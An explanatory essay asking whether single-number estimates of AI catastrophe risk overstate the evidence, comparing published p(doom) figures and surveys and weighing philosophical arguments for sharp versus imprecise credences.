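# Do single-number estimates of AI catastrophe risk overstate the evidence?

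## What a published probability of AI catastrophe says

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers and the people who run AI companies often state how likely they think AI is to end in disaster. Such a figure is usually called p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Wikipedia's *P(doom)* traces the term to AI researchers and the rationalist community, a largely online circle of writers on reasoning and AI. The term spread in 2023, after the release of the language model GPT-4, when well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio began to warn about AI in public.

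In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), agreed that the technology might wipe out humanity. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Coxon's post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had previously put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, according to the same article.

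Critics objected to the number as much as to the warning. Harford (2026) jokingly asked in *The problem with P(doom)* why not "just make up a number". The serious question is whether the evidence about an event with no precedent can support a single figure, or whether the figure suggests more knowledge than anyone has.

### Degrees of belief

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who has made an offer on a house and thinks the seller is a bit more likely than not to accept has a credence of perhaps 0.6, whether or not she tells anyone. A point estimate is a probability stated as one number, as when her estate agent tells her "80%". That may be the agent's exact credence, or the agent may have rounded it or may just want to encourage her.

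The buyer may also wonder how likely it is that a tram line will run past the house in twenty years. She may think 10% is too low and 60% too high, but have no grounds for favouring any number in between. Philosophers call this state an imprecise credence and represent it by a set of probabilities, often written as an interval, with none preferred over the others.

All of these estimates express confidence rather than frequency. An insurer can count fires to price fire cover, but nobody can count AI catastrophes. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, points out that no one has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one. Human extinction can happen only once, so Hubinger's "10%" cannot be a measure of how often it happens. It means that he is at least as confident of it as he would be of drawing the one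 black ball from a bag of ten.

When someone's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe is written as a percentage, it is easy to forget that it is a judgement. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, kept by a group that campaigns to halt AI development, ranks named people's figures alongside Russian roulette, weekly BASE jumping and the yearly risk of a shark attack. The shark-attack risk comes from records of attacks, and the odds in Russian roulette come from the number of chambers. Hubinger's figure comes from his own judgement. It may still be a good guide to action, but a reader cannot check it in the same way.

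Published estimates are also an imperfect guide to what people believe, and ranges show this best. Wikipedia's table gives 10–90% for Jan Leike, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic. Leike gave this range by agreeing with his interviewer's guess on a 2023 podcast from 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, though in the table it looks like a textbook imprecise credence. Asked for his p(doom), Leike replied that he did not find the question very useful, because his answer would depend more on his mood than on any property of the world. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, then offered his own guess of more than 10% and less than 90%, adding that he had not spent long trying to narrow it and that differences within the range would not much affect his daily decisions. Leike replied, "That's probably the range I would give too."

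That may describe an imprecise credence, a sharp credence that changes from day to day, or one that neither man had bothered to work out. A single figure can also come from someone whose view is unsettled. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, the blogger Scott Alexander admitted to going back and forth more than he could justify, then said "around 33%" if forced to name a figure. The published figures alone make Leike's belief look vague and Alexander's look sharp, but their own words hardly support that contrast.

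### One label, several events

"Doom" has no standard definition. Gowers (2026) says at the outset of *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that he means only extinction by AI. Few people who give a probability specify the event this clearly, and the same person's estimate can differ greatly depending on which event they are estimating.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September 2026, is a good example because he specified the events he was estimating. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes two of his estimates from 2023. He gave a 20% probability to most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and 46% to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" over the same ten years. These estimates are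 consistent because the second event includes futures in which most people live on but have lost any say in what happens next. Lists of such estimates, however, give one number per person. Alexander's list, from March 2023, gives 10–20% for Christiano, while Wikipedia's gives 50%.

Yoshua Bengio's estimate has been reported in a similar way. The supplement quotes him in 2023 as putting the chance of catastrophe at "around, like, 20 percent", while Wikipedia's table lists 50%. According to the table's note on that figure, Bengio gave a 50% chance that AI reaches human-level capability within a decade, and a better than 50% chance that AI or its human users would then turn it against humanity at scale. If the second figure assumes the first, the overall probability is above 25%, and the table presents a conditional probability as an unconditional one.

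Surveys help by fixing the wording, but respondents can still interpret the same question differently. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Fifty-nine of them agreed to make their answers public. The median was 25% and the mean 34%, with much of the gap due to nine people who answered 70% or higher. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent wrote that most of their probability of extinction came from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war. Respondents also interpreted "disempowerment" differently. One excluded futures in which human preferences still have major influence. Another put extinction below 10% but considered permanent disempowerment a significant possibility,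 and thought it might not be bad.

Most of these 59 people had already decided that such risks were worth devoting their careers to, so their median is no guide to opinion among AI researchers at large. In 2023, researchers in the wider field answered a similar question, about extinction or comparably severe disempowerment within 100 years. Wikipedia gives their median as 5% and their mean as 14.4%. The summit answers ran from 5% to 95%. That range is expert spread, the distance between different people's estimates. It doesn't show how imprecise any respondent's belief was, since each gave only one number.

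The Forecasting Research Institute asked its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel about something easier to recognise if it happens. In May and June 2026, panel members estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. The panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and forecasters with strong records (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports their answers separately for slow AI progress up to 2030, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

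| Whose estimate | Event | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | Over 10% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Leike, 2023 | A very bad outcome from AI | None stated | 10–90% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Most humans die | Within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano, 2023 | Humanity has irreversibly ruined its future | Within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
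| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, cause unspecified | Before 2100 | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Panel's median expert, 2026, if progress is slow | AI-caused deaths of over 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| Panel's median expert, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI-caused deaths of over 10% of people | By 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | 1% / 5% / 10% |

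A newspaper could call any row of this table the chance of AI catastrophe. The two 25% figures have almost nothing else in common. The panel's figures are conditional on the pace of AI progress, so anyone who wants a single overall number must first decide how likely each pace is. The estimates depend even more on the size of the harm. When the institute asked the same panel about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, the median expert answered 62%.

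Even "more than 10%" is ambiguous. The University of Queensland (2026) reported that experts considered 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. "Catastrophic" meant over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Hubinger's "more than 10%" referred to the deaths of about eight billion people. The supplement also quotes Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind at about 20%, but her interviewer had asked for the probability that she personally would die from AI before 2100.

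Retelling can also change the period an estimate covers. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, correctly quotes Hubinger's post as saying "next decade", but a few lines later refers to the chance that AI will destroy humanity "by 2030", which shortens ten years to about four. She also turns his "more than 10%" into a one-in-ten chance. Hubinger gave a lower bound, which is consistent with a credence of 0.11 or 0.6, but the public argument has mostly been about a point estimate he never stated.

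Part of the variation between published probabilities comes from differences in the event being estimated, so it helps to record the event alongside the number. AI Impacts, a research group, does this in its table of individual estimates, which lists Joseph Carlsmith's 0.05 from 2021 as the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2070 from advanced AI that plans and acts strategically. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median expert gave 20% to a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and 6% to extinction. But clearer definitions won't remove the large disagreements that remain when people estimate the same event. When the Forecasting Research Institute later asked 22 people who disagreed about AI for the probability of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, the worried group put it at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%.

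### Three charges against the number

Even if the event and the period are clear, critics of a figure like Hubinger's tend to conflate three objections that need separate answers.

One objection is that the number misdescribes the evidence. Shendruk writes that 10% "sounds scientific", as if the person giving it knew something the rest of us do not, but that no data support it. The strength of this objection depends on what readers infer from a percentage and whether the speaker gave them reason to infer it. Axios noted that people inside an AI lab can use a 10% p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty, while outsiders hear it as they would hear an aircraft maker's head of safety giving one-in-ten odds of disaster.

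A critic may also object to the belief itself, arguing that with evidence this thin, nobody should have a credence of exactly 0.1 rather than 0.05 or 0.3, and that a reasonable credence would be imprecise. This objection could apply to Hubinger even if he had never posted his estimate. It seldom appears in the press, perhaps because it takes some philosophy to state, but the academic case against sharp numbers starts from it.

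Another charge is that the number should not be published, whatever its author believes. Gold argues that most non-technical people, including journalists, will take 10% from Anthropic's alignment lead for an expert estimate, which turns the first charge into a reason not to publish. Other reasons would apply even if the numbers rested on excellent data. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* objects in a footnote that a single p(doom) does not distinguish between a speaker who thinks the world cannot prevent catastrophe and one who thinks it can but won't. It warns that high numbers could become a self-fulfilling prophecy if most pessimists are of the second kind and the public takes them for the first.

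A person can accept any one of these charges and reject the other two. A forecaster might hold a credence of 0.1 and think it justified, but agree that a bare "10%" misleads, so she would publish the number with a sentence on how little evidence supports it. A philosopher might think that every reasonable person's belief here covers a wide interval, but still give a point estimate to a committee that asks for one, as long as its members understand what the number represents. A lab employee might think the figure is fine both as a belief and as a description, but keep it off social media because he expects people to soon repeat it without the caveats. People who decline to give a number may have any of these reasons.

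All three differ from the charge that the number is too high or too low. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster quoted in the supplement, puts doom at 70% and considers anyone below about 20% very unreasonable. Wikipedia's table lists the computer scientist Yann LeCun at below 0.01%, with the comment that an asteroid is more likely to wipe us out. They disagree about the level of risk, but both express it as a number. If the evidence is too weak to support Hubinger's 10%, it is hard to see how it could support LeCun's figure. People who object to such precise estimates do not all think the danger is small. The footnote with the objection to single p(doom) figures also includes the claim that a 5% chance of killing everyone would be far more than enough to justify shutting down the whole field of AI immediately.

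## The argument that weak evidence calls for a range

Anyone who objects to the belief behind a figure like Hubinger's must explain why a credence of exactly 0.1 would be a mistake, even for a careful person who never published it. Philosophers have looked for such an explanation for decades, mostly using examples about coins and urns rather than AI. James M. Joyce gave the best-known one in *How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005) and in a longer defence of imprecise credences from 2010.

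The argument starts from the premise that a credence should reflect only the believer's evidence. For example, a juror's dislike of the defendant's haircut shouldn't raise her credence in his guilt.

The next premise is that evidence sometimes bears on a claim without favouring one number over its neighbours. Elga, in *Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2010), supplied the standard example. A stranger in the street pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. How confident should an onlooker be that the next object will be toothpaste? She may feel that 1% is too low and 99% too high, but nothing she has seen favours 0.44 over 0.43, or even over 0.6. (Elga himself thinks she should have a sharp credence anyway, because people without one can handle a series of bets badly.)

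If the onlooker still has a credence of exactly 0.44, some of that precision came from something other than her evidence, such as habit or mood, which the first premise rules out. Joyce concludes that her credence should be imprecise and include every number that the evidence leaves open. He wrote that picking one "amounts to pretending that you have lots and lots of information". Carr (2019) quotes this passage in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences* in order to oppose it. Carr also quotes a comparison by Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson, in which someone whose only source for the time is a digital clock showing 4:03 has no basis for believing that it is 36 seconds past 4:03.

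Joyce thinks that even a perfect reasoner with unlimited time would have no grounds for a single number if she had only the onlooker's evidence, so the argument doesn't depend on the limits of human brains. His claim is stronger than the point, which Carr readily grants, that nobody can feel the difference between a credence of 0.8 and one of 0.8000000000000001.

Carr finds that defenders of imprecise credences give two accounts of when evidence is weak enough to call for a range. On the strict account, it is weak enough whenever it fails to settle the objective chance of an event, which covers almost everything except games of chance. A forecaster's 70% for rain tomorrow would then be as much of a mistake as a credence of 0.1 in AI catastrophe, and the argument would give no special reason to object to single numbers for AI. On the looser account, evidence calls for a range only when it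 is very thin or conflicts sharply, as when both sides in a trial make a compelling case or experts with the same evidence remain far apart. This account suits critics of p(doom) better, because it plausibly covers AI catastrophe and doesn't cover tomorrow's weather.

### Two coins that both get 50%

Suppose a coin has landed heads in about half of a great many tosses, and everyone agrees it is fair. A reasonable credence that it lands heads next time is 0.5. A second coin comes from a factory that makes coins of every possible bias, and nobody has tossed it yet. Since nothing favours heads over tails, 0.5 seems right here too. The two credences are equal, even though there is far more evidence about the first coin's bias than about the second's.

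In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of evidence (which way it points) from its weight (how much of it there is). He observed that new evidence can raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but either way we have "a more substantial basis upon which to rest our conclusion", which he called an increase in weight.

Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis, in *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* (2024), show how a single number can fail to reflect a change in the weight of evidence. They imagine a game with an oddly shaped object that can land on side A or side B. A player who knows nothing about how it moves may start with a credence of 0.5 in A. Then a trustworthy friend says she has thrown it in 500 earlier games and that it landed on A in half of them. The player's credence stays at 0.5 even though she now has much more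 evidence.

Joyce's remedy is to represent the believer's state by a set of probability distributions, called her representor. For the fair coin, every distribution in the set gives heads a probability of 0.5. For the factory coin, the set contains a distribution for every bias the coin might have, so her credence in heads ranges from 0 to 1. As a believer with a set like this sees more tosses, the distributions usually move closer together, reflecting what she has learned.

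People with sharp credences can reply that they already distinguish the two coins when they predict more than the next toss. The probability of fewer than 17 heads in a hundred tosses of the fair coin is roughly one in a trillion. For the factory coin, a person who spreads her credence evenly over all possible biases must consider every total from 0 to 100 heads equally likely. Seventeen of those 101 totals are below 17, so her credence is 17/101, or about 17%. She therefore has very different beliefs about the two coins, even though her credence in heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both. Her credence about the fair coin is also more resilient, since a few more tosses would hardly move it.

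That reply is correct. The coin example shows that one number for one event leaves out the weight of the evidence, which is a good reason to say more when publishing that number. But a person with sharp credences may still account for that weight elsewhere in her beliefs.

Joyce also objects that the person with sharp credences has too many opinions. She must consider fewer than 17 heads, to which she assigns a probability of 17/101, slightly more likely than rolling a one with a fair die, which has a probability of 1/6. The difference is 1/606, or less than a fifth of a percentage point. Joyce asks whether this person really knows enough about an untossed coin to say that betting $100 on the die instead would be a mistake.

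A set of probabilities is also an imperfect measure of the weight of evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the case of two equally reliable witnesses, one reporting that a coin favours heads and the other that it favours tails. The range should be wide despite plenty of evidence, because the evidence conflicts. More evidence may not always add weight, either. *Imprecise Probability and the Weight of Arguments* reports Jochen Runde's point that a new finding can reveal that we knew less than we thought. A wide range for AI catastrophe could therefore reflect too little evidence or plenty of conflicting evidence, and a reader could not tell which from the range alone.

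### Mild sweetening

A very small piece of evidence can test whether someone's credence in a claim is exactly 50% or has no settled value. If it was exactly 50%, slight evidence for one side must make her think that side more likely. If she couldn't compare the two sides at all, she may still be unable to after seeing the evidence. Philosophers call the small addition a mild sweetening, because the same test works for choices. A person who can't decide between two very different jobs will usually still be undecided after one employer buys a slightly better coffee machine. If she had thought the jobs exactly equal in value, she would now prefer the one with the better machine.

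DiGiovanni (2025), in *Should you go with your best guess?*, applies the test to whether efforts to pause AI development would lower the risk of extinction or a similar catastrophe. A pause might give safety research time to catch up and governments time to prepare. But it might come too early, when the most advanced systems are still too different from the dangerous ones for safety research on them to help much. Computing power and better methods could build up during the pause and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when it ends. Careful developers might obey the pause while reckless ones kept going. DiGiovanni imagines someone who has thought about this for a long time and still can't say whether a pause is more likely to help, more likely to hurt, or equally likely to do either.

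Suppose this person treats the nearly 34,000 signatures on an open letter in favour of a pause as some evidence that a pause would help. The letter is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. If it later reaches 40,000 signatures, she has slightly stronger evidence. Had her credence that a pause would lower the risk been exactly 0.5, she should now think that it probably will. DiGiovanni finds it more reasonable for her to remain undecided, because 6,000 more signatures don't help settle the considerations that made her undecided.

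She can take the signatures into account and still be undecided. Suppose her credence that a pause would help ranges from 0.4 to 0.7, and the new signatures are 1.1 times as likely to appear if it would help as if it wouldn't. Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise probabilities, multiplies the odds for every credence in that range by 1.1. A credence of 0.5 would rise to about 0.52, and her range would move to about 0.42–0.72, which still includes 0.5. To lift her whole original range above 0.5, she would need evidence more than 1.5 times as likely if a pause would help as if it wouldn't. To bring it all below 0.5, she would need evidence more than 2.3 times as likely if a pause wouldn't help as if it would. She leans towards a pause in the sense that weaker evidence would settle her in its favour than against it.

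In the essay, DiGiovanni aims to show that going with a best guess isn't the only rational option. He is writing about the credence itself, not how to report it. He does not claim that credences about AI risk must be severely imprecise, and says he isn't confident that they should be imprecise enough to affect decisions even in the pause example. He leaves the argument about particular practical questions for later.

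The example concerns the direction of an effect, whereas p(doom) concerns the size of a risk, but the test works for any probability. Suppose someone says her credence in AI catastrophe is 0.1, so she is as confident of it as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. If a white ball is removed, the chance of drawing black rises from 10% to about 11%. If her credence is exactly 0.1, she must now consider the black ball more likely than the catastrophe. Many people who give a figure of 10% would probably be unable to say which was more likely, even if the bag held only seven balls.

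In principle, the test distinguishes imprecise credences from sharp ones, but a shrug doesn't prove that a person's credence is imprecise. Carr points out that people can be unsure what their own credences are, so someone who shrugs might have a sharp credence but not know it to the nearest percentage point.

### Whether total ignorance means 50%

Scott Alexander says thin evidence is not a reason to avoid giving a number. In Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, he describes a fair coin, a coin that is probably biased, but towards an unknown side, and an unidentified process whose outcomes someone has sorted into two bins and arbitrarily labelled "heads" and "tails". He gives heads 50% in all three cases. He argues that the number describes the balance between the outcomes and doesn't measure how much anyone knows. Applying this to AI, he concludes that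 someone with "zero knowledge" of whether AI could destroy the world should put the probability at 50%.

The extension doesn't work. It relies on the principle of indifference, which tells people to divide their credence equally among possibilities when they have no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how they list the possibilities:

- If the outcomes are "AI destroys humanity" and "AI does not", each gets 50%.
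- If they are "AI destroys humanity", "humanity survives but loses control of its future" and "humanity stays in control", each gets about 33%.
- If catastrophe requires three independent things to happen, say that someone builds a powerful enough system, that it has harmful aims and that nobody stops it, and each gets 50%, then the probability of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%.

A person who knows nothing has no reason to prefer one list to another. If she does have a reason, such as thinking that the three hurdles describe the danger better, she is no longer relying on ignorance. Alexander's unidentified process avoids this problem because the labels on the bins are arbitrary. Swapping "heads" and "tails" would change nothing, so she should give them equal credence. "AI destroys humanity" and "AI does not" are not interchangeable, since the second covers an enormous variety of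 futures.

Quantities on a scale cause the same trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from climate science, in which ice falling through a cloud can be described either by how long it stays in the cloud or by how fast it falls. Suppose we know only that the ice takes between one and four hours to fall through the cloud. If we spread our credence evenly over the time, the probability that it takes less than two hours is 1/3. If we spread it evenly over the speed, which ranges from a quarter of a cloud to one cloud per hour, the probability that it falls faster than half a cloud per hour is 2/3, even though this is the same event. The principle of indifference gives no way of choosing between the two answers, but an imprecise credence can include both.

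Alexander makes a better point in the same passage, which is that nobody starts with zero knowledge about AI. Everyone knows that most technologies have not destroyed the world and that the world has lasted for a very long time, which argues for a low probability. But AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts is, so the record of past technologies is only a partial guide. A person can weigh what she knows and reach an estimate, and Alexander's is a 20% chance that all humans are destroyed before 2100. He didn't derive that figure from the principle of indifference, so the principle's failure doesn't undermine it.

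This does not establish a sharp credence either. Joyce can agree that the rarity of past catastrophes should lower the number and that AI's peculiarities should raise it, and still ask what determines how much weight each should get. Alexander concedes that counting technologies cannot give the number "exactly", and he offers no other procedure that would. His evidence may rule out 50% and 0.001%, but it doesn't obviously rule out 10% or 30%, and an imprecise credence could include both.

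### A toss that widens a belief

Roger White argued in *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence* (2010) that imprecise credences lead to absurd results when new evidence arrives. He imagines someone who has no idea whether a claim is true, and a friend who knows. The friend paints over the markings on a fair coin, then writes whichever is true, the claim or its denial, on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin, and it lands with the claim facing up.

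Before the toss, her credence in heads was 0.5, since the coin is fair, and her credence in the claim ranged from 0.1 to 0.9. Now she can see that the coin landed heads if the claim is true and tails if it is false. Her credence in heads must therefore equal her credence in the claim, so at least one of the two has to change.

White thinks the woman in the example should keep her credence in heads at 0.5, because the coin is fair and she has no idea which side is which. Her credence in the claim must then be 0.5 as well. But seeing the sentence on the coin gave her no evidence about whether it is true, so that credence must have been 0.5 from the start. If White is right, she could never reasonably have had an imprecise credence, and 50% is the correct response to ignorance.

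The usual rule for imprecise credences gives a different result. It applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the representor. Take one that gives the claim a probability of x. The claim can land facing up in two ways. Either it is true and the coin landed heads, which has probability 0.5x, or it is false and the coin landed tails, which has probability 0.5(1 − x). The probability of heads, given that the claim is facing up, is therefore

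0.5x / (0.5x + 0.5(1 − x)) = x.

Since x runs from 0.1 to 0.9 across the set, so does her new credence in heads. She began with a sharp credence about a fair coin, looked at the coin, and ended up with hardly any opinion. Philosophers call this dilation. She could have predicted it, which makes it stranger, because her credence in heads would have widened the same way if the denial had landed facing up.

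Joyce accepts the result and defends it, and the formula gives him good grounds for doing so because it applies equally to people with sharp credences. Someone whose credence in the claim is 1/3 must lower her credence in heads to 1/3 when she sees the claim facing up, even though the coin is just as fair. White's assumption that heads stays at 0.5 therefore fails for anyone with a sharp credence other than 0.5 in the claim. It also cannot hold for everyone who lacks evidence, because someone with no idea which of three outcomes will occur could play the game once with each and would have to give each 50%, for a total of 150%.

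The predictable widening is harder to explain away. Part of the answer is that an interval shows the lowest and highest probabilities in the set, but not which distributions give them. A distribution that gives heads 0.1 when the claim lands facing up gives it 0.9 when the denial does. Each result has a probability of 0.5, so the average is 0.5, the original credence. The expected probability of heads likewise stays at 0.5 under every other distribution in the set. The interval is 0.1 to 0.9 in both cases only because the distributions that give low values in one case give high values in the other.

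Whether this answer is enough depends on what the set represents. Weatherson (2016), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, distinguishes two readings. On the first, the distributions are like advisers among whom the believer hasn't chosen, so whatever is true of every adviser is true of her. On the second, the set is like a parliament, whose opinion is something more than its members' opinions. The answer to White works well for advisers, since none of them does anything odd. But it still seems odd for a parliament to have a settled view on a fair coin and lose it by looking at the coin. Weatherson notes the philosopher Seamus Bradley's argument that the best replies to dilation are available only on the adviser reading.

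Weatherson still defends the parliament reading, because he needs it for a separate argument for imprecise credences. In that argument, someone watches an endless string of 0s and 1s and tries to tell whether it repeats. Gordon Belot proved that if her credences are sharp and she stays open to changing her mind, she must be certain in advance that she will eventually settle on the right answer, even though she would fail on a huge class of strings. Weatherson thinks this certainty is unreasonable and that someone with imprecise credences can avoid it. Anyone who wants both his argument and the easiest reply to White must find a way to combine the two readings.

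Dilation means that people with imprecise credences can't count on new evidence to narrow them, though it doesn't show that such credences are incoherent. A forecaster who gives a range for the probability of AI catastrophe might learn something relevant next year and reasonably end up with a wider range.

### Sharp credences about unclear evidence

Carr accepts, at least for the sake of argument, that some evidence doesn't support any particular number, but she denies that the credence must then be imprecise. Unclear evidence may instead call for an additional belief, namely uncertainty about which credence it supports.

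On this view, a forecaster could have a credence of exactly 0.1 in AI catastrophe and also doubt that 0.1 is the right response to her evidence. She might think 0.03 or 0.3 is about as well supported. Her doubt would be part of her beliefs about what the evidence supports, and her credence in catastrophe would remain precise. Carr argues that such beliefs can record more than a set of credences does, because a set only includes or excludes a number, while a forecaster can consider 0.1 much better supported than 0.3 without ruling 0.3 out.

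Carr also answers the charge that having a sharp credence means claiming information one lacks. A person with a credence of 0.5 that the factory coin will land heads doesn't believe that its chance of heads is 0.5. She has no idea what the chance is, and thinks it is probably something else. In giving 0.5, she describes her own state of mind precisely without making a precise claim about the coin. Likewise, someone can have a credence of 0.1 in AI catastrophe without believing that its objective chance is one in ten.

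Carr uses an example to argue that an unclear standard need not require an unclear response. In it, someone promises a lecturer £100 for wearing neon yellow trousers, and the lecturer arrives in a pair that are borderline neon yellow. It may be indeterminate whether the promise is binding, but that hardly creates a duty to pay in some indeterminate way, such as by hiding £100 near the lecturer. Likewise, it may be indeterminate which credence the evidence requires, even if the believer must have a sharp one.

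These replies rebut the strongest version of Joyce's charge by showing that a sharp credence need not contain a false claim about the evidence. But they don't help the forecaster decide which number to have, which is the question she most wants settled. Carr says that her view doesn't answer this question and shouldn't, because when evidence is imprecise we should withhold judgement about which credences are rational.

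Carr mentions, as an option, a principle that would let the forecaster use her doubts to work out a single number. If she gives equal credence to 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3 each being the best-supported figure, she could take their average, 0.14. But Carr warns that she may be just as uncertain about the weights, and DiGiovanni bases his reply on that uncertainty. The distributions in a representor stand for different ways of weighing the considerations, and the believer had no grounds for preferring one way to another. If she had grounds for precise weights, she would not have needed the set. DiGiovanni grants that she could name weights if forced to, but doesn't think a forced answer has to be what she believes.

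The two sides still disagree about comparisons. A forecaster with a credence of exactly 0.1 has to judge, for any draw from any bag of balls, whether catastrophe is more likely than that draw. Carr can say that these judgements only express the forecaster's state of mind. But "catastrophe is less likely than drawing this ball" is a judgement about catastrophes and balls, and Joyce can fairly ask what evidence the forecaster has for it when the two probabilities differ by one percentage point.

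### Where a range should end

Someone who gives a range to avoid choosing one arbitrary number has to choose two arbitrary endpoints instead. If no evidence favours 0.1 over 0.11, it is hard to see what evidence could favour 0.02–0.4 over 0.02–0.41. Carr raises this problem for the jellyfish bag, where someone who settles on 0.2–0.8 has to explain what was wrong with 0.2–0.80001.

She could say that both ranges are reasonable and that she may adopt either. Carr replies that people with sharp credences can say the same about 0.1 and 0.11. The argument that sharp credences are a mistake would then fail.

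She could also avoid choosing endpoints by using the whole range from 0 to 1 whenever she doesn't know the objective chance. Her credences in almost all everyday matters would then run from 0 to 1, and many would stay there. Radzvilas and colleagues describe this problem, which philosophers call inertia. A set that wide can include a distribution equivalent to having already seen a million coin tosses, nearly all of them tails. A hundred heads in a row would hardly change that distribution, and for any amount of evidence the set may contain another that would change even less. Someone with a credence like this about AI catastrophe could watch decades of events without learning anything from them.

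DiGiovanni prefers to admit that the edges of the range are vague. A person may be unable to say whether 0.42 belongs in her range, just as she may be unable to say how many grains make a heap, and the interval is only a rough model of her belief. Carr replies that it is natural to give borderline numbers less weight than those in the middle. Once every number has a weight, she argues, the model is just a sharp credence combined with uncertainty about what the evidence supports. DiGiovanni answers, as he did to averaging, that the believer may have no grounds for precise weights.

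He also argues that a range reduces arbitrariness, even if it can't remove it. The comparisons with balls in a bag support this. If an event has a known probability of 0.105, moving a sharp credence in catastrophe from 0.1 to 0.11 reverses the verdict from "less likely than the event" to "more likely". If the event's probability is 0.405, moving the top of a range from 0.4 to 0.41 changes the verdict from "less likely" to no verdict. An arbitrary endpoint can make the believer say too much or too little, but a small shift can't reverse her opinion unless the range is very narrow.

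The difficulty also depends on whether the range is meant to describe the belief completely. Carr notes that the statistician Peter Walley, a leading defender of imprecise probabilities, usually treats it as incomplete. On that reading, the range records only what someone has worked out so far about her own credence, and an endpoint of 0.4 needs little justification because it only marks where she stopped. Leike's 10–90% could easily be a range of this kind. But such a range doesn't support Joyce, because the person who reports it may have a sharp credence somewhere inside it.

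## What evidence the published estimates rest on

Whether beliefs about AI catastrophe should be imprecise depends partly on how much evidence there is, so it matters where the published estimates come from. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster has only three ways to convince a sceptic. She can point to how often similar things have happened, derive the probability from a model of how the world works, or ask the sceptic to trust her judgement. They think all three fail for human extinction by AI, and conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates.

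### Past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Those drivers are the reference class, the past cases from which the insurer calculates a frequency. No class is uniquely correct, since the insurer could use drivers in the same city, of the same age or with the same type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that this choice might change the estimate by 20% or so, which an insurer can tolerate.

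The choice of reference class matters more in politics. They quote the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on the prospect in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but Tetlock thought a forecaster could treat a Greek exit as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. These classes may give different frequencies, but they all contain events fairly similar to a Greek exit.

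An unprecedented event can sometimes have a well-supported probability. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists can estimate the risk. They have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extend that relationship to impacts larger than any on record. They can also use nuclear test data and some physics to work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky with dust and cause agriculture to collapse worldwide. The frequency of impacts above that size gives the risk.

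Gold's point that no one has observed an extinction caused by AI is therefore not decisive by itself. The asteroid estimate works because the same physics governs small and large impacts. Small AI failures are common too, but no known law connects the number of chatbots giving bad advice to the chance that a far more capable system escapes human control.

The asteroid and AI estimates also differ in their baselines, as a reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted. The asteroid figure describes what would happen if nobody tried to deflect the asteroid, which is useful for deciding whether to try. AI has no such baseline, since it exists only because people build it, and companies work on controlling their systems as part of making them useful.

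Narayanan and Kapoor list three reference classes that forecasters have considered: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. They reject all three because none bears on whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

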